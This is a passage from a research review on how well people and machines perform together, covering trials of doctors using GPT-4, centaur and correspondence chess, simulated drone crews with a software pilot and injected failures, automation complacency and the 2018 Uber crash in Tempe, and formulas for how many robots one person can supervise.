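Vaccaro and colleagues also report that pairs did better on both measures when they divided the work, and that people gained more when the AI gave explanations, which the 2024 analysis had not found. They tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory. The *p*-value of 0.031 for the link between divided work and synergy is therefore weak evidence, though the link agrees with the three earlier experiments.

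A second agent, built on a model from a different company, rechecked the agents' work on random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers did the human checks themselves, on equally small samples. Errors at this rate would probably not reverse the main results, but they could easily change the result for a subgroup of a few experiments.

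### Doctors with and without a language model

The most closely matched recent comparisons come from medicine. Two research teams gave doctors the same written cases, used the same scoring scheme and tested versions of GPT-4. In the first trial, published in 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases and had to list possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, and propose next steps.

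Access to a language model made almost no difference to physicians' scores in one study. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, and an adjusted difference of 2 points (plausible range −4 to 8). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers planned that comparison only as exploratory, but the gap is large, and physicians who had the model gained little of that advantage.

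One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more structured way of working. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. Of 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and 43 answered first and could then revise.

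| | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the structured procedure with the improvement because the doctors' unaided scores and the model's scores were similar in both trials. This is plausible, but nobody randomised doctors between the old and new procedures, and the second group may have had more experience with chatbots. The 75% also appears to come from the first answers of the doctors who later revised, so it is a fair baseline for that group but a less direct one for the other.

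Neither arrangement produced synergy. The pairs' scores did not differ significantly from the model's. The abstract presents this as a sign that AI can complement clinicians, but a doctor who reads the AI's answer first and copies it would also score close to 87%. Showing that the doctors contributed something would require evidence that they corrected the model's mistakes.

When doctors answered first, the AI's analysis was less independent than the design intended. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly separate list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of them, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answers had apparently influenced the AI's, so the AI could repeat the doctor's errors.

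The AI's help mostly removed very low scores, which matters for robustness because doctors who used it were less likely to get a case badly wrong. On the parts of the test that would guide treatment (the final diagnosis and next steps), doctors who answered before consulting the AI then improved their scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. A hospital would want to know how serious those 12 declines were.

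Other trials show how much the size of the benefit depends on the task:

- In a trial that *Calibrated Reliance* also reviews, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians on questions about managing patients by 6.5 points, at a cost of about two extra minutes per case.
- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, a model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5. Neither gain was significant.
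- In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians went from 59% to 83% once they had a model's help, and less experienced ones from 42% to 69%.
- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions removed the measurable differences between junior doctors and blood specialists on five cases.

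Doctors seem to gain most on rare diseases, which few of them have experience with. However, the last two studies compared doctors before and after they saw the model's output, so part of the gain could come from having a second try.

The benefit can also come with new errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions from 46 physicians. The invitation did not warn them that the model would be wrong on some questions, which made the test closer to ordinary use. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also made mistakes by following the model's wrong answers.

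*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports synergy where the meta-analysis gives least reason to expect it. In this trial, 68 students diagnosed three cases. Those with GPT-4o, a later version of the model, named the right disease 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it, and they also did better than the model alone. The students, though the weaker member of the pair, may have added something, perhaps because they could also consult ordinary reference material. But with only three cases, one unlucky answer from the model alone could account for a large difference.

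Most of these trials are too small to detect modest synergy. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) gives a typical calculation, in which a trial with 35 physicians in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 360 in each group. Trials this small can therefore easily miss a gap of two to five points, like the one between Everett's pairs and the model, whichever scores higher.

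### When the machine is far ahead

The doctors in the two matched trials worked with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The agents that compiled *AutoAnalysis* ran on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, several generations newer. To see how a stronger machine affects the pair, we can assume that the person is right on 75% of cases and that the person's errors are independent of the machine's.

| Machine alone | Share of split cases in which the machine is right | Most the person could add |
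|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 18.8 points |
| 90% | 75% | 7.5 points |
| 97% | 92% | 2.3 points |

The middle column gives the *d* that the pair needs to match the machine. A split case is one that only one member gets right. With the strongest machine, the pair has to side with the right member in 92% of split cases, and the simplest way to do that is always to follow the machine. To do better than the machine, the pair has to recognise cases among the remaining 8%, where only the person is right.

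By this arithmetic, synergy in average scores should become rarer, though not impossible, as machines overtake people. If the person always defers to the machine, the difference between the pair's score and the machine's is zero. It becomes negative when the person overrides good answers more often than bad ones. The 2024 figure of −0.54 for experiments with a stronger AI suggests that people often did this.

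The last column can also be read in terms of failures. A machine that is right 97% of the time fails on 3% of cases, and a person who caught every error they were able to catch would remove three-quarters of those failures. This is optimistic, because the person would have to find about two bad answers in every hundred and make errors unrelated to the machine's.

### Freestyle chess

Chess gives a longer record of what happens to a pair after the machine overtakes the person. In freestyle chess, players may consult any computer during a game, and enthusiasts call the player and computer together a centaur. The main tournaments were a series of eight held online from 2005 to 2008. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* reports that top engines (chess-playing programs) pulled ahead of the best human players in about 2005, so the machine was already the stronger member of these teams.

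The anecdote about novices beating masters comes from this series. *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of centaur chess, quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. In the formula, a good process raised *d*, because the human partner chose openings that suited the team's engines and decided which engine to follow when several disagreed.

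Kasparov's lesson is based on wins by a few memorable teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis, instead compares the quality of play. It uses Stockfish 4, an engine newer than any the teams had, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups were equally good, each should make up about half of any list of the best performances.

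Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when players were ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but just under half when ranked by how much each move worsened the position by Stockfish's evaluation. The second measure seems more relevant, since a player can choose a different move from Stockfish that is just as good. The engines in one large set of matches also had more time per game than the teams, which would have helped the engines. The results suggest that the best teams played at least as well as the best engines of the day, but not that adding a person reliably improved an engine.

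Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, shows more precisely what people once contributed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) a position in which a leading opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time also recommended it because the line wins a pawn, but the resulting endgame is a draw because the defender can set up an unbreakable blockade. Edwards studied the position before the game, found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, and won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

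In a 2017 game he prepared a bishop move that seems at first to lose a piece. He says the idea came from a human and a computer confirmed it. A former highly ranked player makes a similar point in the forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, saying that people compare several engines, learn the weaknesses of each, and search published openings for mistakes. All of these contributions came from knowledge that a single engine did not have on its own.

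Edwards believes that newer engines, which judge positions with neural networks, have removed most of these opportunities. He won his title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to a summary on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in that championship ended in draws. In one of them, Edwards spent 37 moves coaxing his opponent into advancing a single pawn. He then had to give up the plan because it needed more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He thinks slow manoeuvres like this are perhaps the main chance a person still has to add something.

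TechSpot puts the chess engine Stockfish's rating at about 3,653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Under the standard rating formula, a player 800 points behind can expect about one point from a hundred games. This is only a rough guide, because engines mostly earn their ratings against other engines, and people against other people. But a person that much weaker will seldom be right when the engine is wrong.

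The draws show that one well-equipped centaur can rarely beat another, but not that an engine without a person would have done equally well. Sound play by both sides in chess usually leads to a draw, and when both sides almost never lose, any small advantage from the human partner won't show up in the results. A match between centaurs and unaided engines would have the same problem unless it started from unbalanced positions, where a slightly better choice could still decide the game.

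## What happens when a machine fails or the situation changes

The chess games and most of the advice experiments took place in conditions that both the human and the machine were prepared for. Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona, which has studied simulated drone crews since 1997, has also tested crews with unexpected events and deliberate failures.

### A software pilot in a crew of three

In the simulation, three crew members use one drone to photograph ground targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer sets the camera and judges whether each picture is good enough. They communicate only by typed messages, and information about each target should pass in a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed, and the photographer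 reports whether the picture was good so that the crew can move on.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which 30 crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The navigator and the photographer were always students new to the task. The pilot was a third student in ten crews, a software agent in another ten, and in the last ten an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

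The Air Force Research Laboratory built the agent from about 2,400 rules in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. The agent had a vocabulary of 58,000 words and could read misspelled messages, but it misunderstood enough ordinary phrasing that the researchers gave its teammates a template for writing to it.

| Pilot | Crew's mission score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at each target | Quality of teamwork (1 to 5) |
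|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | 293 | 608 | 820 | 2.2 |
| Novice | 249 | 765 | 866 | 2.3 |
| Expert | 398 | 854 | 939 | 3.2 |

The expert's crews did best on every measure. The agent's crews scored 44 points more than the novices' crews, but with ten crews in each group this could be chance. Based on the reported *p*-value of 0.178, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points in the novices' favour to about 110 in the agent's. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of crew performed equally well, but this range is too wide to show that. The agent itself flew worse than the novices, and its crews were less efficient at getting a good photograph once they reached a target.

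In four of its 50 missions, the agent stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they sent well-formed messages on time. In the comparison of mission scores, the researchers replaced the scores from those four with statistical estimates, which is reasonable for comparing crews whose members are all working. But these missions were the most useful for studying robustness, because the machine had actually failed, and the averages don't show how the two people coped.

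### Why unshared information hurt the crew

Team researchers call volunteering information *pushing* and asking for it *pulling*. Cooke and colleagues found that crews with the agent pulled more than they pushed. Cooke (2019) adds in the talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* that these crews gave fewer status updates and repeated more of their requests.

The talk includes about ten minutes of messages from one of these crews, in which the agent sent three messages, all questions. It asked about the permitted radius around one point and twice asked which point came next. The answers arrived about 32, 56 and 140 seconds later. The drone keeps moving while the crew waits, so a late answer can leave too little time to agree on an altitude before it reaches the target. A considerate human pilot might have hinted to the navigator that they would soon need the next point, but the agent did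 not.

In earlier trials, the agent averaged 889 over 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the human novices' 765. With human partners it scored 608. The two settings differ in more than the partners, but the gap suggests that trials without people can badly overstate how well a machine will do in a team. This is the duet problem that Johnson and Vera describe, since the agent could fly but could not coordinate with its teammates.

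People's beliefs about a machine could also have changed how they communicated. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave every crew a human pilot but told half the crews that the pilot was a machine. The crews told this offered the pilot more suggestions, reported less workload in later missions and liked the pilot more. So the belief alone affected behaviour, but it hardly explains why the real agent failed to anticipate what others needed.

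To measure coordination at each target, the researchers recorded when the navigator gave the information (*I*), when the pilot and the photographer negotiated (*N*), and when the photographer gave feedback (*F*). They combined the three times as

*κ* = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

If the information comes at 0 seconds, the negotiation at 60 and the feedback at 120, *κ* is 2. A value above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, as it should, and a value below 1 means it came too late.

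The researchers examined how *κ* varied from one target to the next using a Lyapunov exponent, which is negative when a sequence tends to return to its pattern after a small deviation and positive when small deviations grow. The agent's crews had the most stable pattern. On a separate measure, messages flowed most predictably in the agent's crews, less predictably in the expert's and least predictably in the novices'. Cooke infers that coordination has a "sweet spot" between rigidity and chaos.

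The experiment doesn't show that making a rigid crew more flexible would improve it. The expert knew the task better and followed a script, and that skill could explain both the high scores and the moderate stability. Moderate stability could still help, because a crew needs settled habits to do routine work quickly and enough flexibility to respond to a surprise.

The comparison with the expert does show that one member can improve a whole team's teamwork. The navigators and photographers were novices in all three groups, but crews whose pilot communicated well were rated almost a point higher on teamwork. A software pilot that communicated as well might also improve a novice crew's teamwork.

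### Roadblocks and deliberate failures

During the missions the experimenters also introduced "roadblocks", unexpected events such as an unplanned target. To overcome a roadblock, the crew had to notice the change in time, and the members whose help was needed had to act. Cooke and colleagues report that the agent's crews and the novices' crews did equally well at this, and that the expert's crews did better than both. But *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, the 2026 review, states that teams with machines score significantly lower on this kind of test. It may be referring only to the comparison with the expert's crews.

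Cooke's talk describes a later experiment that focused on failure. An experienced experimenter in another room played the software pilot, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method, so that the "agent" would fail in chosen ways at chosen times. Crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Each mission after the first included one display failure and one failure by the pilot to understand its teammates. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyber attack sent the drone into the wrong area while the pilot kept sending normal-looking messages.

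| What went wrong | Times each crew faced it | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|
| A display failed | 9 | 65% |
| The pilot failed to understand a message | 9 | 64% |
| An attacker misdirected the pilot | 1 | 41% |

The attack was presumably harder to notice because the pilot's messages gave no sign of trouble, and someone had to compare them with the drone's actual position. However, 41% is nine crews out of 22, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. (The talk gives the number of crews as 21 in one place and 22 in another.) The attack also came when the crews were most tired and had only ten minutes left. The result doesn't firmly establish that attacks are harder to overcome than ordinary failures.

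With practice, crews became better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's failures to understand. Cooke suggests that crews handle a broken display by coordinating with one another, whereas their response to a failing teammate may depend more on attitude and trust. Trust in the pilot did fall during the experiment. Alternatively, the later failures may simply have been harder, since the schedule did not spread the three versions of each kind evenly over the missions.

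The researchers also sorted the crews into high, average and low performers by mission score, target score and the number of failures they overcame. The high performers had better teamwork ratings and reported more workload than the average crews. The low performers trusted the pilot least. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) also found that trust was related to performance in a simulated drone crew. This doesn't show that distrust made crews fail, because a crew that has just lost several targets after its pilot misread messages has good reason to trust the pilot less.

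### Measuring recovery

A yes-or-no score for each failure doesn't show how a crew recovered or how long it took. Cooke's team therefore also looked for changes in the pattern of activity. For each second of a mission, they recorded a symbol for who was sending messages to whom, and they did the same for the controls and for the vehicle's state. They then calculated the entropy of each sequence within a moving window of time. In its standard form this is

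*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the window that the system spends in arrangement *i*. If only one arrangement occurs, for example because nobody sends a message, *H* is 0. If four arrangements take up equal time, *H* is 2. A sudden change in entropy suggests that the crew has started to work differently.

*Reorganisation time* is the time from the start of a failure to the peak of this change. When the pilot failed to understand, the crews that overcame the problem tended to reorganise the controls and the vehicle's movements quickly. When a display failed, the successful crews took longer to reach the peak change in their communication, perhaps because they kept talking until they had worked out which reading was wrong.

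Reorganisation time can't measure robustness on its own, because a short time isn't always good. It also detects any kind of change, so a crew that reorganised in ten seconds around a mistaken explanation would look fast without having recovered. A better report of recovery would include how far performance dropped, how long it stayed down, and what level it returned to.

### Replacing a teammate or adding one

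None of these drone experiments tested whether a human-machine pair is more robust than either member, because nobody flew the missions alone and no machine did the whole job without people. The comparison crews contained three people, so the results show what happens when a machine replaces a human teammate. A crew with a machine could do worse than an all-human crew and still be more robust than one person working alone. The experiment with deliberate failures had no comparison group, since every crew had the same imitation agent.

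*When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) used a more controlled version of the same design in a search-and-rescue experiment. Working in teams, 42 people searched a burning virtual building for victims. Each team had a mission commander, a safety officer who watched for dangerous gas, and a navigator who gave directions only when a teammate asked with a set phrase. The navigator was a human in some three-minute searches and a robot in others. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot so that it gave the same advice as the human.

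Teams found 4.7 victims on average with the human navigator and 4.2 with the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. But they stood still to discuss their next move for 6.2 seconds with the robot and 1.0 second with the human, and the commanders trusted the robot less. The content of the advice was the same, so these differences can't be due to missing information, unlike those in the drone crews. The pauses were short for a three-minute search, and they varied so much that a few teams may account for most of them.

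Spenceley and Mehta also recorded brain activity. The commander's and safety officer's signals were slightly more synchronized when they worked with a robot, and teams with more synchrony found fewer victims. But the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and the differences in synchrony were tiny (0.382 against 0.373 at one site, on a scale from 0 to 1). The experiment included no failures, so it shows how a team adjusts to a robot in ordinary work but not how it would recover from a fault.

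The maritime review goes further and infers that teams with machines have a "structural rigidity" that all-human teams don't. It bases this partly on drone research and applies it to remotely controlled ships, where delays and limited bandwidth could make poor coordination more harmful. But the review also gives a reason to doubt that only machines are rigid. It suggests that before the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS in 2018, the people on the frigate's bridge had settled on a mistaken picture of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it.

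The drone crews may also have been rigid because of the technology of the time. A current language model could read free-form messages that the 2016 agent could not, so its teammates would probably no longer need a template. Knowing when a teammate will soon need something is a separate ability, and only repeating the experiment with a newer agent could show whether it comes with better language skills.

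Reviews of the wider literature don't fill the gap. O'Neill and colleagues sorted the 76 studies in their review by what the experimenters had varied, such as the agent's characteristics, team make-up, task, training and communication. These variables help explain why some human-machine teams do better than others, but not whether any of them beats a person or machine working alone. They also write that researchers know much less about how such teams succeed than about how human teams do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and judged that adaptability is "often underexamined".

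Some study designs come closer to testing whether a human-machine pair is more robust than either alone. In *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023) had people play an arcade-style game with a machine or another person, and in one condition the players worked separately. A test of robustness could use the same setup, add a condition in which the machine plays alone, and introduce a fault halfway through.

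### Detect, understand, decide, act

Research on people who supervise automation comes closer to testing whether human-machine pairs are more robust, because many of these experiments compare a person working with a machine to a person doing the same task manually.

Taking over from a failed machine involves four steps. The person has to detect that something is wrong, understand what has happened, decide what to do, and act. All of them must fit into the time available:

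*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>available</sub>

Each step of the takeover can also go wrong. If a person has a 90% chance of getting each step right when the earlier ones went well, the whole takeover succeeds only 66% of the time.

**Detecting the failure.** The person may miss a failure because they aren't watching the machine. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four in five when it kept changing. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, so the participants with manual tasks could have seen the ones they missed but had learned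 to direct their attention elsewhere.

The National Academies' committee describes a general pattern in which organisations, often having installed automation so that people can do other work, find that this work draws attention away from the automation. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision, and a clearer display helps only after someone has looked at it.

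The maritime review distinguishes two forms of overreliance: errors of *omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of *commission*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The people who missed engine failures made errors of omission, and the doctors who adopted a language model's wrong diagnosis made errors of commission.

When a machine fails, a person who has only been monitoring it may have to work out the speed, the surroundings and what has just changed, which someone who had been flying or driving would already know. The committee gives three causes of this out-of-the-loop problem: poor monitoring and misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and lower engagement when a person has little to do. The person therefore starts losing situation awareness before the failure. An alarm can prompt them to start regaining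 it but can't fill in what they missed.

The person then has to choose between continuing to trust part of the system, switching it off, or asking for help. These options may be unfamiliar, because the machine handles the ordinary cases and leaves the unusual ones to the person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who regard people as unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. In the committee's summary of her argument, the human contribution becomes more crucial as automation advances, but the person becomes less likely to have the manual skills for it. Workload also tends to jump at takeover, when the person needs to do the most demanding kind of thinking.

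Drivers can take a long time to resume control of an automated car. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers who were asked to take back control on a motorway when there was no danger took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Drivers would presumably respond faster in an emergency, so these times don't predict emergency reactions. But a system designed for the average driver will leave too little time for slower ones, and a driver with hands on the wheel may not yet understand the situation.

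These steps explain what researchers call the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. The committee quotes Onnasch and colleagues, who reviewed experiments with different degrees of automation. They found that more automation improved results when everything worked but also made people more dependent on it, which could make performance worse when it failed. A pair with more automation starts from a higher score and drops further when the automation fails.

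People can become worse at correcting a machine's failures when the machine fails less often. In a hypothetical example, a machine fails on 10 tasks in 1,000, and the person, who sees failures regularly, corrects nine of them, leaving one. An improved machine fails on only one task in 1,000, but the person now expects no trouble and corrects just 30% of the failures, leaving an average of 0.7 per 1,000 tasks. The improved pair is safer, but it has only 30% fewer uncorrected failures, even though the machine is ten times as reliable. Safety estimates for a pair therefore can't rely on the correction rate of people who worked with an older machine.

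### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was sitting behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

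The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator received an audible alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

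The operator had spent much of the drive looking down at a phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, began to steer just before it, and braked afterwards. The takeover failed at the detection stage, which left too little time for the other three stages. The Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It was relying on that one person to stay attentive through a long, mostly uneventful task and catch the software's mistakes.

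The crash also shows why the errors of a machine and its human backup may be related even when they have different causes. The software misjudged a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. But it is easier to look away when a car has driven itself well for hours. Multiplying the chance of a software error by the normal chance that a driver is distracted would therefore underestimate the risk. One accident isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen, and because the software was an early test version, the crash is weak evidence about the reliability of current robotaxis.

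### Giving the person more to do

Many researchers respond that the out-of-the-loop problem comes from a bad division of work. A designer can automate part of a task and leave the person an active role. For instance, a machine might gather information and suggest options while the person decides, or the person might set a plan that the machine carries out.

The National Academies' committee reports that people working with intermediate levels of automation have better situation awareness than people working with fully automated systems, but judges the improvement "generally insufficient" to overcome the problem of people being out of the loop. Machines that help people see and understand events are least likely to put them out of the loop, while machines that do everything from collecting data to taking action are most likely to. Advice on decisions can help if people can easily see the basis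 for it, but it can also bias them.

In the experiment reported in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people worked with several simulated drones at different levels of autonomy. The two higher levels reduced stress and workload and improved performance, but participants had trouble detecting the agent's mistakes when they could only veto its decisions. Ratings of the team's effectiveness peaked at the second-highest level, perhaps because it reduced people's work while still keeping them informed. A system tested only on workload and average performance could therefore look best at a level where people are poor at catching errors.

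Another approach is to have the person regularly do the task by hand. The committee cites experiments in which periods of manual work increased people's engagement and improved the combined performance of person and machine. These periods may also slow the loss of skill. In one experiment the committee cites, Kaber and Endsley found that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, and the share of time under automatic control mainly affected workload. If this holds more widely, short periods of manual work can't fully make up for a level of automation that leaves the person uninformed the rest of the time.

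Either the person or the machine also has to decide when to change the level of automation. In *adaptive* automation the machine makes the change, for example when the person's performance drops, and in *adaptable* automation the person makes it. According to a 2021 review by Calhoun that the committee cites, the few studies comparing the two generally favour adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference. A person who makes the change can also prepare for it. In an emergency, however, the person may be too busy to hand anything over to the machine.

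A machine can also back up a person. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, as can happen when the pilot loses consciousness or loses track of the terrain. The committee reports that the system has been credited with saving multiple lives. The relevant comparison here is with a pilot flying without the system, so these rescues are direct evidence that adding a machine can make a person more robust to one kind of failure.

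This arrangement avoids the hardest parts of a human takeover because the machine doesn't get bored, has one clearly defined danger to detect, and has a prepared response. Those advantages would shrink if it had to recognise any unforeseen problem. The committee still warns of complacency, since pilots who count on a last-second rescue may take less care to avoid danger.

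## How many machines one person can supervise

When a machine rarely needs help, its designer will usually want one person to supervise several. An air force would like one pilot to direct a group of uncrewed jets, and a robotaxi company would like one remote employee to help many cars. This makes the person a weaker backup, because a machine in trouble may have to wait while they help another. Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can supervise while each still performs acceptably.

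### Deriving the formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes how a robot works well for a while after its user turns away, then becomes less effective as it drifts off course, meets an obstacle or runs out of instructions. *Neglect time* (*NT*) is how long the robot's effectiveness takes to fall below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* (*IT*) is how long the person needs to bring it back up.

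Each cycle of running and being helped lasts *NT* + *IT*, and the robot takes up *IT* of the person's attention in that cycle. The person can therefore serve

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

robots before running out of time. If a machine can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the person can attend to 120/20 = 6 other machines before the first one needs help again, which makes seven in all.

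When one person supervises seven machines, six are running unattended at any moment while the person deals with the seventh. Whether the seventh also gets work done during that time depends on the machine. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* gives the example of a car, which moves while the driver steers but needs almost constant attention, so a person can drive only one. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up and then runs for days or months.

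Fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. Either doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds or halving the interaction time to 10 seconds raises the fan-out in the example to 13. But a higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. As Olsen and Goodrich point out, a designer can lengthen neglect time just by making the robot slower, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing.

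The formula also leaves the person no spare time, because seven machines at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of seven is 4.9, so under that limit the person in the example should supervise at most four machines.

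### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell object that the basic formula assumes a person who notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. They distinguish three kinds of waiting:

- a machine waits while the person works out what to do and sends the command;
- it waits in a queue while the person helps another machine;
- it waits because the person has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help.

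The time spent deciding is already part of *IT*. The printed equation has "IT(WTI)" in the denominator, which looks like a multiplication but means that this decision time is included in *IT*. The corrected formula is therefore

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

where *WT* is the time in queues plus the time during which nobody has noticed the problem. If each 20-second interaction in the example comes with 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

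It makes sense to count the time that problems go unnoticed against the person's capacity, because the person isn't helping any machine during that time. Each machine then takes up 40 seconds of a 160-second cycle, so four machines fill it. Counting queueing time is harder to justify, because while one machine waits, the person is helping another, and the formula already counts that help as the other machine's interaction time. Counting it again makes the estimate too low. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction, and queues made up the smallest share of the waiting in their data.

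Those data came from 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated attack drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a change of plan and the other had 13. Three participants used each of four displays: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline on which the computer pointed out busy periods and recommended changes, and a timeline with drones that armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

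On average, the drones waited 82 seconds for participants to decide and send a command, 35 seconds in queues, and 264 seconds because nobody noticed they needed help. For example, participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threatened area. When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits in the formula for the busier session, the estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest for the drones that fired by themselves.

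The display with recommendations was meant to reduce workload, but its users became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to remove busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of drones that needed immediate attention. A tool added to help people supervise more machines may therefore need supervision itself.

Three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the experiment doesn't show performance falling as the number rises. The drop of up to 67% is in a calculated limit. The formula treats the waits as fixed, though they would presumably be shorter with two drones and longer with eight.

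### Why the formula overestimates

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that this was because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. They also gave it short, easy goals, since they didn't trust it with long ones, and often kept watching it while it ran.

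Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with *activity time*, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. To measure fan-out directly, they gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. Some of the paid students made little effort, so the researchers switched to races in which eight people competed at once to find ten targets for cash prizes.

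| Type of robot | Robots kept moving, many obstacles | Robots kept moving, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at every obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 |

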